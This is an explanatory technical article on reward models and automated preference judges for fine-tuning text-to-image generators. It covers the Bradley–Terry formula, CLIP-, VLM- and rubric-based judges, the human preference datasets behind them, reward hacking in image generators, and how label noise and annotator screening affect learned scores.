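# Reward models for text-to-image fine-tuning and the reliability of automated preference judges

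## What is a reward model for images, and what is it used for?

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written prompt. A reward model takes the prompt and the image and returns a score, which is used in place of a person's opinion. Developers fine-tune the text-to-image model to raise this score. Fine-tuning involves far more images than a panel of people could look at, so developers collect human opinions once, train the reward model on them, and use it to score the remaining images.

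An automated judge is a program that scores an image, or picks the better of two, in place of a person. A judge becomes a reward model when someone uses its scores to train an image generator. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey mostly about language models, defines reward models broadly enough to include fixed rules, but for images they are usually neural networks trained on human preferences.

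### How a generator draws, and what its training leaves out

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both begin with random noise and turn it into an image over a series of steps. Training runs the other way. It takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the image is clean and at $t=1$ only noise remains. In between, the mixture moves along a straight line from image to noise, with velocity $\epsilon - x_0$. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture, the time $t$ and the caption $c$, and has to predict that velocity. Its loss is the squared error:

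$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (\epsilon - x_0) \big\|^2$$

The generator makes a new image by starting from fresh noise at $t=1$ and following its own predicted velocity back to $t=0$. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which covers the preference training of an Alibaba generator, uses 40 steps. The early, noisy steps settle the layout, and the late ones fill in texture. Because the noise differs each time, one prompt yields a different image on every run, and everything below depends on this variation.

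This loss does not take viewers' judgements into account. A network that minimised it perfectly would reproduce the training images, including dull snapshots, in the proportions in which they occur. Small faults that a viewer spots at once, such as a sixth finger, also add little to the squared error because they change only a tiny share of the pixels. Xu and colleagues list compositional harmony, texture, stylistic coherence and prompt faithfulness (how fully the image shows what the prompt asks for) among the qualities the loss does not directly capture.

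Better training data helps up to a point. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes about 10,000 final steps of supervised training on strictly filtered, partly hand-picked images. But supervised training only shows the generator existing images. It never scores the generator's own output, where errors such as a sixth finger appear.

### From one vote to a training signal

Given the prompt "a green bicycle leaning against a yellow door", a generator might draw one image with the right bicycle and door but flat light, and another with lovely light but a green door. A person looks at both and clicks on one. The prompt, the two images and the click make up a preference pair.

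The click records only which of the two images the person chose, and its meaning depends on the question they were asked. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instruction used for Pick-a-Pic, a widely used public dataset, as "Click the image you personally prefer." If someone follows that instruction and chooses the second image for its lovely light, the dataset records that the second image won, but not that its door was wrong.

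A judge then learns from many such clicks. Developers usually tie its scores to the clicks with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is an assumption about people: the chance that they prefer one image over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the standard form. Write $r(x,c)$ for the judge's score of image $x$ under prompt $c$, $x_w$ for the image the person chose and $x_l$ for the other one. Then

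$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training adjusts the judge so that the clicks people actually made become as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\big)\big]$$

Suppose the judge scores the chosen image 1 point higher than the other. The predicted chance of that choice is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. The same formula gives the following chances for other gaps.

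| Score of the chosen image minus score of the other | Predicted chance of the choice | Loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

A pair that the judge gets wrong adds much more to the training loss than a pair it gets right, so training adjusts the judge most where it disagrees with the person.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 4 is meaningless without other scores for the same prompt. The formula also places all images for a prompt on a single scale. If A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 1 point above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time. Such a judge can therefore represent two groups with opposite tastes only as an average.

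Pairwise comparisons don't provide an absolute scale, so Xu and colleagues compared two reward models built on the same kind of network, one trained on pairs and the other on people's ratings from 1 to 5. They preferred the images produced by training with the ratings-based model and switched to it. They show side-by-side sample images as evidence but no count of votes, so the result is best read as one team's experience.

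In the last stage the generator draws a batch of images for a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Algorithms differ (some skip the judge and train on the preference pairs directly), but Su and colleagues state the common objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,c)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

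Here $p_\theta$ is the generator under training and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the base model, which is the generator before this stage. The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the generator's output has drifted from the base model's, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. No person sees the images in this stage. If the judge scores the green door higher, training shifts the generator toward green doors.

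### From the first experiments to current generators

Researchers applied this loop to images in 2023, after it had worked for language models. According to Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human feedback and used it to fine-tune a diffusion model. Another group built the Human Preference Score (HPS), a classifier that rates generated images. A third built ImageReward, a general-purpose judge, from experts' preferences and then tuned a generator directly on its scores. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, also came out in 2023. These judges are still widely used, but their successors have much larger datasets. Su and colleagues count about 130,000 pairs in ImageReward's dataset and more than a million in that of HPSv3, from 2025.

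Developers now treat preference training as a regular stage of production. The Qwen Team ran it after 960,000 steps of ordinary training, with separate reward models for aesthetics, the match between image and text, and portraits. Xu and colleagues report that the full post-training pipeline raised the generator's arena score from 1115 to 1193. This score is a chess-style Elo rating that a website computes from users' blind votes between pairs of images. On the usual Elo formula, a 78-point lead means winning about 61% of the votes against the base model.

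Other companies give similar accounts. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan Foundation Model Team, 2025) describes training on preference pairs to remove distortions, followed by reinforcement learning on in-house reward models for style, composition and lighting. ByteDance used CLIP, an older network that matches images to captions, as the reward model for Seedream 2.0. For Seedream 3.0, it switched to vision-language models, which read images and text and answer in text, and scaled them from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters (*Seedream 3.0 Technical Report*, 2025). Seedream 4.0 also went through human-feedback training before it reached the company's Doubao and Jimeng apps (ByteDance Seed, *Seedream 4.0*, 2025). *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which describes another family of generators, calls such training crucial to state-of-the-art quality.

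These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and none covers OpenAI's or Google's generators. Mannering and colleagues write that most open-weight generators (those anyone can download) on the LMArena leaderboard have undergone some form of preference training.

### Four jobs for one judge

Besides fine-tuning, developers can use a judge without changing the generator's weights. The easiest way is best-of-N selection, which means generating N images for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. This requires generating N images for every one the user gets.

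Developers also use judges to choose what a generator learns from. The Qwen Team drop image–caption pairs that CLIP scores as poorly matched, and at higher resolutions they add an aesthetic filter. Tencent's team started with more than 10 billion images and kept less than 45% of them. One of their filters was an aesthetics model based on criteria for colour, light and composition written by the company's artists. Xu and colleagues also filter prompts. They generate several images per prompt with the base model, score them with the reward models, and keep only the prompts whose scores vary widely. This saves computing time, but it probably also removes some prompts where the images differ in ways the reward models cannot detect, and the generator might have needed work on those prompts.

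The fourth job is evaluation. To test HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent's team had a vision-language model check images against 3,500 points taken from 500 prompts.

Using one judge for several of these jobs can compound its errors and then hide them. Suppose a judge scores strong colours too high. Filtering with it leaves a training set with strong colours, using it as a reward model pushes the generator further in the same direction, and best-of-N selection picks the most strongly coloured candidates. If someone then evaluates the result with the same judge, the stronger colours raise the score and look like an improvement. Using different judges for different jobs helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and judges trained on similar votes may well share the same errors.

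A milder overlap between training and evaluation can arise with human voters. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Arena, the company behind the leaderboard, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million Arena votes. They combined it with checklist-based rewards to fine-tune an open generator, FLUX.2-dev, which then gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. The leaderboard uses human votes, so the gain was not measured by the automated rewards used in training. But any preferences peculiar to Arena's voters affected both the training and the ranking.

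### Reward hacking and the two kinds of error

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward model's score while the quality it should measure stays level or falls. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, using either their own reward model or PickScore, the score kept climbing while the actual quality soon levelled off and then got worse. The problems they had to guard against included garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift toward photorealism, even with prompts for cartoons. Reward hacking can happen quickly. When Xu and colleagues applied the training signal at all 40 drawing steps, the images degraded within a few iterations, and they switched to training on a subset of the steps. The generator doesn't need a plan to hack the reward, because each update moves it toward whatever scored higher.

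The harm done by a judge's errors depends on whether they are random. Here, an error is random if it is unrelated to any feature the generator could learn to produce. A judge typically gives the same image the same score every time, so random errors vary from image to image. If scores are typically off by 1 point in either direction, the error in the average score of 100 unrelated images is about 0.1. Training on such a judge is slower and noisier, but on average it still moves the generator in the right direction.

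A systematic error consistently affects images that share a feature. If a reward model gives every image with a blurred background an undeserved half point, the average error over 100 such images is still half a point, and the generator can raise its score by blurring the background. Under the Bradley–Terry model, half a point turns an even match into a predicted 62% chance of winning. Pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs on which a judge picks the image that people picked, does not distinguish systematic errors from scattered ones. Two judges can both be right on 75% of pairs, one with scattered mistakes and the other with mistakes that all favor the same feature, but the generator can exploit only the second judge's mistakes.

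In four of the five preference models they tested, Mannering and colleagues found what looks like a bonus for attractive faces. Of 40 facial attributes, attractiveness tracked the score most closely. Whether this is an error depends on what the score is used for. Their volunteers also ranked more attractive faces higher, even when comparing two real photographs, so a model that does the same is predicting people's preferences correctly. But the bonus is an error if the score is meant to measure image quality, or whether the generator drew the plain face described in the prompt.

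Some of a judge's errors look random on a test but have a systematic effect in training. Su and colleagues gave four widely used judges a photograph with two captions that disagreed about where an object was. The judges picked the correct caption between 49% and 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Such a judge has no bias towards left or right, but a generator trained on it gets no reward for putting the object in the correct place. Its score depends instead on what the judge can detect, such as colour or sharpness.

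## How does an automated judge score an image?

The way a judge scores an image against a prompt largely determines what it can detect. Some judges compute the score in a single step. Others first write an assessment, answer a list of questions, or measure where the objects are.

A made-up example helps to compare them. The prompt is "a green laptop left of a pink pizza", and a generator has drawn three images for it:

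- The *faithful image* has the right objects, colours and positions, but the light is flat and the keyboard has melted into a smear.
- The *mirrored image* is beautifully lit and has the right colours, but the laptop is to the right of the pizza.
- The *colour-swapped image* is just as well lit and shows a pink laptop left of a green pizza.

The verdicts on these images below are illustrative. They follow from the design of each judge and are not test results.

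### A vector for the prompt and a vector for the image

The simplest learned judges start from CLIP, which has two halves. A text encoder turns the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), and an image encoder turns the image into a vector of the same length. CLIP's original training on captioned images brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, kept this structure for PickScore:

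$$r(x,c) = E_{\text{txt}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot T$$

The first dot is an inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. $T$ is a learned constant that sets the scale. Kirstain and colleagues fit the scorer to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. When a user declared a tie, the target is 50% for each image. The fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs, so this kind of judge takes little compute to train once the votes exist.

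HPSv2, introduced in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), uses the same calculation with different votes. When scoring an image, it multiplies the inner product by 100, and the results fall in a narrow range. On animation prompts, the average scores of the generators in the paper's benchmark ranged from 23.3 to 28.2, so a one-point difference is large.

The image encoder in these judges never receives the prompt, which enters only at the final multiplication. The encoder therefore produces the same vector for the mirrored image whether the user wanted the laptop on the left or on the right. The faithful and mirrored images contain the same objects in the same colours, so their vectors probably differ little in anything that relates to the prompt. The colour-swapped image is also difficult, because its correct caption would use the same words as the prompt in a different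 order. A CLIP-based scorer would detect a missing pizza. It would also give a higher score for the better light, since people's votes reward that, and would probably rank both attractive images above the faithful one.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines the words and the image earlier. It uses BLIP, another network pretrained on images and text, with cross-attention, which relates each word to different regions of the image. A small network then turns the combined features into a score. This gives the judge a way to connect "green" with the laptop in particular, so it has a better chance of catching the swapped colours. With the same training data, BLIP's accuracy in predicting people's choices was only about two percentage points higher than CLIP's.

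ImageReward also uses a different scale. Its average scores for six generators ranged from about −1.2 to 0.3, so a developer who wants to combine ImageReward with HPSv2 has to rescale the scores first. Otherwise the judge with the larger spread of scores dominates the sum.

### Larger networks that still return one number

HPSv3 replaces the paired encoders with a vision-language model (VLM) of about 7 billion parameters. The image and prompt go through the same layers, which can relate them to each other repeatedly. A small added network, called a scalar head, then converts the model's internal state into a score, in place of the written answer a VLM would normally produce. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AutoRubric-T2I* that scoring an image this way takes about 160 times as much computation as using a CLIP-based judge.

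HPSv3 may not give the mirrored image a lower score, even though many VLMs can identify which of two objects is on the left when asked. HPSv3 is trained only to predict people's choices. If those choices seldom depended on left and right, the scalar head may not use that information even when the layers below it contain it.

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a judge from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose core is a diffusion transformer with about 8 billion parameters. The generator's encoder first compresses the image into a latent, the compact grid of numbers on which the transformer works. Because the transformer was trained on noisy latents, the judge adds a little noise to this one ($t=0.005$ in the mixing formula used to train generators). The latent and the prompt then pass through the transformer together. At four of its 38 layers, the judge averages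 the image features over all positions, and a small network turns the four averages into a score. If the generator being fine-tuned uses the same kind of latent, the judge can score its latents directly, without decoding them into pixels. In the paper's test, this was 1.65 times as fast as HPSv3.

A network that has learned to draw keyboards should have useful information about what they look like, so the smear would probably lower the faithful image's score more under DiT-Reward than under the other scorers. The reversed positions might lower the mirrored image's score less, because averaging over positions can blur which object was on which side, although the individual features may still encode it. Training experiments by Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. DiT-Reward led to more realistic images, while HPSv3 kept a small advantage in prompt faithfulness, even though both judges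 learned from the same mixture of preference data. Yang and colleagues suggest adding the transformer's text features, which DiT-Reward currently leaves out.

### Judges that write before they decide

A developer can also use a general-purpose VLM as a judge without training it. The VLM takes the prompt, one or two images and an instruction, and outputs text. If it is given two images, it picks a winner. It can also score a single image, but this works poorly with small models because they give the same few scores repeatedly. Kao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, score the two images of each preference pair separately. Their results imply that it gave both images the same score in about 63% of the pairs in MMRB2, a benchmark of expert judgements.

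RewardDance, a reward model from ByteDance, avoids ties between images by using a probability as the score. The VLM receives an image, a reference image and a question about whether the first is better. The score is the probability that the VLM assigns to the word "yes", so two images that would both get a written "yes" can still have different scores.

Comparing images is often easier than giving each one an absolute score, but it is less convenient in training. Kao and colleagues generate 24 images for each prompt. Scoring them one at a time takes 24 assessments, while comparing every pair takes 276.

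UnifiedReward is a single vision-language model (VLM) fine-tuned for several judging tasks. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two later versions. UnifiedReward-Think writes out its reasoning but applies fixed criteria. UnifiedReward-Flex adapts the criteria to the context, but doesn't state how much each criterion counts or what an image must show to earn a given score.

RationalRewards, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, built on an 8-billion-parameter VLM, writes a critique and then scores each quality from 1 to 4, with decimals allowed. For a newly generated image the qualities are faithfulness to the text, physical and visual quality, and the rendering of any lettering. The difficulty was finding critiques to learn from, because preference datasets record only which image won. Wang and colleagues produced them in three steps:

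1. A larger VLM receives the prompt, both images and the human choice, and writes a justification for that choice.
2. The same VLM receives the justification without the choice. If it cannot recover the choice, the justification is dropped. About 72% survive.
3. The smaller model learns to write such justifications from the prompt and images alone.

To prepare the judge to score single images, they then had the larger model assess each image separately, giving it the surviving justification as a hint.

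This check shows that a justification fits the choice, but not that the person chose for that reason. Suppose someone preferred the mirrored image to the faithful one because of its light. The larger model might cite the keyboard instead, and the justification would pass the check because the mirrored image's keyboard is better. RationalRewards would then learn a plausible reason that played no part in the vote.

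Writing a critique lets a VLM judge compare the prompt with the image piece by piece. The judge might note that a laptop is on the wrong side and lower the faithfulness score. But if it misreads the positions, the critique will repeat the mistake and read just as fluently as a correct one.

### Turning the prompt into questions

Question-based judges score an image on a list of questions set in advance. TIFA (2023) uses a language model to turn the prompt into short questions with expected answers. A second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match. For the laptop prompt there might be five questions: whether there is a laptop, whether there is a pizza, what colour each one is, and whether the laptop is on the left. If the second model reads each image correctly, the faithful image gets 5 out of 5, the mirrored image 4 and the colour-swapped image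 3. The melted keyboard doesn't lower the score because no question covers it.

VQAScore uses a single question, such as "Does this figure show a green laptop left of a pink pizza?", and takes the probability of "yes" as the score. It needs no separate step to write questions. But the score doesn't show which part of the prompt an image failed, and a VLM that is insensitive to word order might give all three images a high score.

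These checks cover only what the prompt states. AutoRubric-T2I tries to learn from human choices what else matters. It applies one list of about 20 rules to every image, whatever the prompt. For each rule $\rho_j$, a VLM returns its probability of answering "yes, the image satisfies this rule", and the score is a weighted sum:

$$r(x,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,P(\text{yes}\mid \rho_j, x, c)$$

Kao and colleagues started from 256 preference pairs. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial VLM, explained each human choice and extracted general rules from its explanations. Qwen3-VL-8B then checked whether each image satisfied each rule. Logistic regression found the weights that best predicted people's choices, with a penalty that pushed the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. In each of ten rounds, Gemini received 16 pairs that the current rules got wrong and proposed new rules. The method kept only rules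 with positive weights, so satisfying a rule can never lower an image's score.

The weights show what such a judge rewards. In the list that Kao and colleagues learned for Qwen3-VL-8B from HPSv3's data, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, concerns realistic and sophisticated lighting. A rule that the image must include all the main subjects has a weight of only 0.10. Another, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, including object counts, when the image is much more attractive overall. No rule in the list mentions left or right. In the corresponding list learned from PickScore's data, one rule mentions spatial arrangements among several other requirements. Its weight is 0.22, about 2% of the total, while a rule against smudged textures and other artefacts has a weight of 1.14. With those weights, the smeared keyboard could easily lower the faithful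 image's score more than the wrong layout lowers the mirrored image's score.

RubricRM writes a new rubric for every prompt. Kan and colleagues trained it to choose three to five criteria, give them weights that add up to 100%, score both images on each criterion from 0 to 4, and prefer the higher weighted total. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a flooded cranberry bog with geese flying in a V. The judge gave prompt adherence and realism 30% each, and composition and logical consistency 20% each. One image received full marks, for a total of 4.00. The other scored 2, 1, 1 and 0:

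$$0.3\cdot 2 + 0.3\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 1 + 0.2\cdot 0 = 1.10$$

A rubric for the laptop prompt would almost certainly cover the colours and might well cover the positions, but the verdict would still depend on the weights. Suppose objects and colours count 30% each, and position and visual quality 20% each. The faithful image gets full marks except for a 1 on quality, and the mirrored image gets full marks except for a 0 on position. The faithful image wins by 3.4 to 3.2. If quality instead counts 30% and position 10%, the mirrored image wins by 3.6 to 3.1 with the same individual scores.

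### Measuring with an object detector

GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, replaces most of this judgement with measurement. Its prompts come from templates that specify objects, counts, colours or positions. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in the image, and a fixed rule checks the result against the prompt. The rule checks position by comparing the coordinates of the boxes, while CLIP classifies the colour of each cropped object. The image passes only if it meets every requirement.

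A combined check of this kind would pass the faithful image and fail the other two for the right reasons. It would also pass an ugly image if the detector still recognised the objects, so the melted keyboard would not affect the result. Because the detector was trained on photographs, in which pizzas are rarely pink, it might miss a correctly drawn pink pizza and fail a good image. The method also works only for requirements that can be translated into boxes and labels, so it can't assess a prompt such as "a melancholy harbour in the style of a woodcut".

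### One number or several

Much of the information that a scalar judge lacks is lost before training. ImageReward's annotators rated prompt alignment, fidelity and harmlessness separately and then ranked the images overall, but the model learned from the overall ranking. Wu and colleagues collected a single ranking for HPSv2 and acknowledge that prompt alignment and visual appeal can conflict. A judge trained on such rankings learns how annotators weighed the two on average. Kirstain and colleagues saw the effect in PickScore, which sometimes chose the prettier image even though it was less faithful to the prompt.

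That average may suit no particular user. Someone making a diagram needs the laptop on the left, while someone looking for a mood may not care. When a scalar score rises by half a point, a developer also cannot tell whether the generator has become better at placing objects or at lighting them. Kao and colleagues show an image that a generator trained on HPSv3 made for a prompt about a chef's hat behind a snowball. The image included a person the prompt hadn't asked for, but it still got a high HPSv3 score. On their rubric, it scored well for visual quality and poorly for prompt details and structure.

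Rubrics also compress an image's qualities into a single score. AutoRubric-T2I adds up its weighted answers, and the generator trains on the total, just as it would with PickScore. But a developer can read the weight on each rule and change it, for instance by raising the 0.22 on the rule that covers spatial arrangements.

This approach takes more work per image. Kao and colleagues compare the work each method requires in the table below, which includes RubricRL, an earlier method that generates a checklist for each prompt and weights every item equally.

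| Kind of judge | Human preference pairs | Judge calls per image | Arithmetic operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based scorer | 137,000–798,000 | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹¹ |
| VLM-based reward model | 10,000 to over 100,000 | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| General-purpose VLM, no training | 0 | 1 | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| RubricRL | 0 | 10 | not given |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 256 | 20 | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |

In a training run with 10,000 prompts and four images for each, AutoRubric-T2I makes 800,000 calls. The method does save human labels, but its figure of 256 pairs somewhat overstates the saving, because it also uses an existing reward model to help select those pairs and a commercial VLM to write the rules. RubricRM handles all its criteria in one response, but it generates that response word by word, and it needed about 32,000 preference pairs for text-to-image training.

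The questions can also be flawed. One of AutoRubric-T2I's rules is that omitting a primary environmental descriptor is a worse failure than a mistake in lettering. This rule compares two kinds of fault, so no single image can satisfy or violate it. The VLM still returns a probability, which enters the score with a weight of 0.61. In another list, learned for a larger VLM, the rule with the second-largest weight is about glass sculptures. The judge is instructed to answer "yes" when a rule mentions something the prompt does not, so for most prompts this rule should add the same amount to every image's score and not affect the ranking.

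Rubrics written for each prompt vary with the model that writes them. Kan and colleagues had three commercial models write rubrics for the same image pairs and the same human choices. The overlap between Gemini's and GPT's rubrics covered at least half of the shorter rubric in only 47.5% of cases. Kan and colleagues argue, correctly, that different criteria can validly support the same choice, but this also makes a rubric weak evidence of why people chose as they did. They warn against reading a rubric as a guaranteed causal explanation.

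Separate criteria can also overlap. In the cranberry example, the losing image had odd horizontal stripes across the bog, and the written assessment listed them as a flaw under prompt adherence, composition and logical consistency, although the instructions require each criterion to cover one distinct aspect. A correct verdict can also include a wrong score. For the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot", the reference assessment gave the losing image 4 points for its theme and the winner 2. During training, RubricRM gave the loser 2 and the winner 3, and still picked the right winner because of the camera angle and the drawing's structure.

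## Where do the human preferences come from, and what does filtering change?

PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, HPSv3 and Arena's reward model each learned mainly from a different collection of human votes. The newest public collection is HPDv3, which Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built for HPSv3. The collections differ in who voted, which images they saw and how developers handled doubtful votes.

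| Dataset | Who judged | Pairs | Source of the images | Agreement between people | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | Annotators from a labelling company | 136,892 | Stable Diffusion | 65.3% | Hiring test, inspection, relabelling |
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app, on their own prompts | 583,747 at first, later over 1 million | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, SDXL variants | 68.0% (outsiders against users) | Bans for abuse and very fast voting |
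| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | 798,090 | 9 generators, plus photographs | 78.1% | Hiring test, spot checks |
| HPDv3 | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus Midjourney users | 1.17 million | 16 generators, plus photographs | 76.5% (a different measure) | Entry test, agreement threshold |
| Arena votes, April 2025 to June 2026 | Voters on the public leaderboard | About 5 million | More than 100 generators | Not given | Removal of careless voters and poor prompts |

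### Who voted, and on what instructions

In the Pick-a-Pic app, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the images. The user saw two at a time and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one and asked again, until the user changed the prompt. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict these users' choices. The predictors scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing (a tie could earn half a point). Even a careful outsider can guess wrong, because a short prompt leaves out much of what its author had in mind.

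Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic occur more than 50 times and account for 34.9% of its examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave examples from frequent prompts less weight so that PickScore would not overfit to them.

The preferences in ImageRewardDB come from paid annotators, who judged images made from other people's prompts. ImageReward took 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public archive of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and images. Annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted their separate ratings of the images' qualities. When the criteria conflicted, the guidelines mostly put fidelity and harmlessness above matching the prompt, but an image that matched the prompt clearly better could still win if it was only slightly worse in other respects.

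Under HPDv2's guidelines, annotators should choose the more attractive and less distorted image even if the other one fits the prompt better. They should use the prompt to decide only when the two images look about equally good. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and the recommended winner has elf ears where the horns should be, because the other cat is badly malformed. HPDv3's annotators had to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together. According to the supplement to *HPSv3*, their instructions included the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation".

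If HPSv2 or HPSv3 ranks a beautiful image with the wrong layout above a plain but faithful one, it may have learned the rule its annotators followed. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Pick-a-Pic's users had no such rule and PickScore sometimes makes the same choice.

The annotators for ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 also worked with machine translations of the prompts. Wu and colleagues warned the HPDv2 annotators that capitalised names might be mistranslated. Xu and colleagues let the ImageRewardDB annotators judge the image as a whole if they did not understand part of the text. If a translation lost a detail, every annotator who relied on it missed that detail.

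### Noise or taste?

The images probably account for much of the difference between HPDv2's agreement rate and ImageRewardDB's lower one. All of ImageRewardDB's images come from Stable Diffusion, while every pair in HPDv2 compares two different sources, some far apart in quality. HPDv2's annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but 65.2% of the time when they compared it with version 1.4, which is almost exactly ImageRewardDB's average. HPDv2's higher rate therefore does not show that its annotators were more careful. Wu and colleagues list them as experts in one table but describe them in the text as average people without training in art.

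Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3 and 59.9% for HPDv2, which they take as evidence that HPDv3 is better constructed. Their measure must differ from the one Wu and colleagues used, which gave 78.1% for HPDv2. Some of HPDv3's higher score may come from easier comparisons, because it includes images from GLIDE and other old generators alongside carefully selected photographs and images from the much newer FLUX.1-dev.

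During fine-tuning, a reward model has to rank several images that one generator made for the same prompt. These images are usually close in quality, and people agree least on such pairs.

An agreement rate also can't separate mistakes from differences in taste. Suppose each annotator independently chooses image A with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

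If $q$ were the same for every pair, ImageRewardDB's 65.3% would correspond to $q \approx 0.78$. The same votes would result if everyone preferred A but clicked on the wrong image 22% of the time, or if 22% of people preferred B and nobody made a mistake.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in most cases it is hard to tell whether annotators disagree because of noise or because of different aesthetic criteria. Knowing who cast each vote would help, since a person's taste, unlike random error, recurs across their votes, but HPDv2 does not record this.

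The same network learns different preferences from different datasets. Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3's architecture on one older dataset at a time. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of the choices in Pick-a-Pic's test set but only 61.0% in ImageRewardDB's. The version trained on ImageRewardDB did better on ImageRewardDB (65.5%) but worse on Pick-a-Pic (64.4%). Careless clicking alone would not produce this pattern. The prompts, images, instructions and people all differ between the datasets, so the experiment does not show which matters most.

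### What random mistakes do to the scores

Suppose people prefer image A to image B with probability $P$, and chance flips a fraction $e$ of the labels. A label in favour of A can arise in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label survived, or the annotator preferred B and the label flipped. Adding the two gives

$$P_{\text{seen}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

With $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, this is 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model the gap between two scores equals the log-odds, $\ln\big(P/(1-P)\big)$. A judge that fits the noisy labels therefore learns a gap of 1.05 where the true one is 2.20. For other pairs, the same error rate has these effects:

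| True preference for A | True score gap | Preference seen in the labels | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The noise shrinks large reward gaps more than small ones. Even when one image is obviously better, it gets at most 80% of the labels, so the learned gap can't exceed $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$.

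This also makes the score gaps inconsistent. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The true gaps add up to 4.39 between A and C. With noisy labels, each of the two smaller gaps shrinks to 1.05, for a total of about 2.1, but comparing A with C directly gives a gap of only 1.34. No three scores can fit all of these gaps, so the judge's scores can only approximate them.

As long as $e$ is below one half, the order of the two images in each pair stays the same. With enough votes, best-of-N selection should therefore still pick much the same images. Fine-tuning is more sensitive because it weighs the reward against the KL penalty. Halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty's weight $\beta$, so the generator stays closer to the base model. If a developer cleans the labels without changing $\beta$, the larger gaps move the generator further from the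 base model.

Random mistakes also make votes less informative. For a pair that people prefer 60 to 40, the lead over an even split falls from 10 percentage points to 6. Detecting the smaller lead just as reliably takes about $(10/6)^2 \approx 2.8$ times as many votes. A developer can therefore compensate for random mistakes by collecting more votes, and Ban and colleagues got better generators from judges trained on more votes.

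### Screening the voters

The most direct filter removes careless voters. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who voted at an unreasonable pace or ran several copies of the app at once. Ban and colleagues dropped careless voters and low-quality prompts from the Arena data before training.

Paid annotators usually have to pass a test first. For HPDv3, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and each candidate had to match their choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random. Someone who clicks at random has about a 0.6% chance of passing, but the test also tends to exclude careful people whose taste differs from the artists'. A careful person who agrees with the artists on 60% of pairs has a 5% chance of passing, compared with 63% for someone who agrees on 80%, the convergence rate that Ma and colleagues report for the artists themselves.

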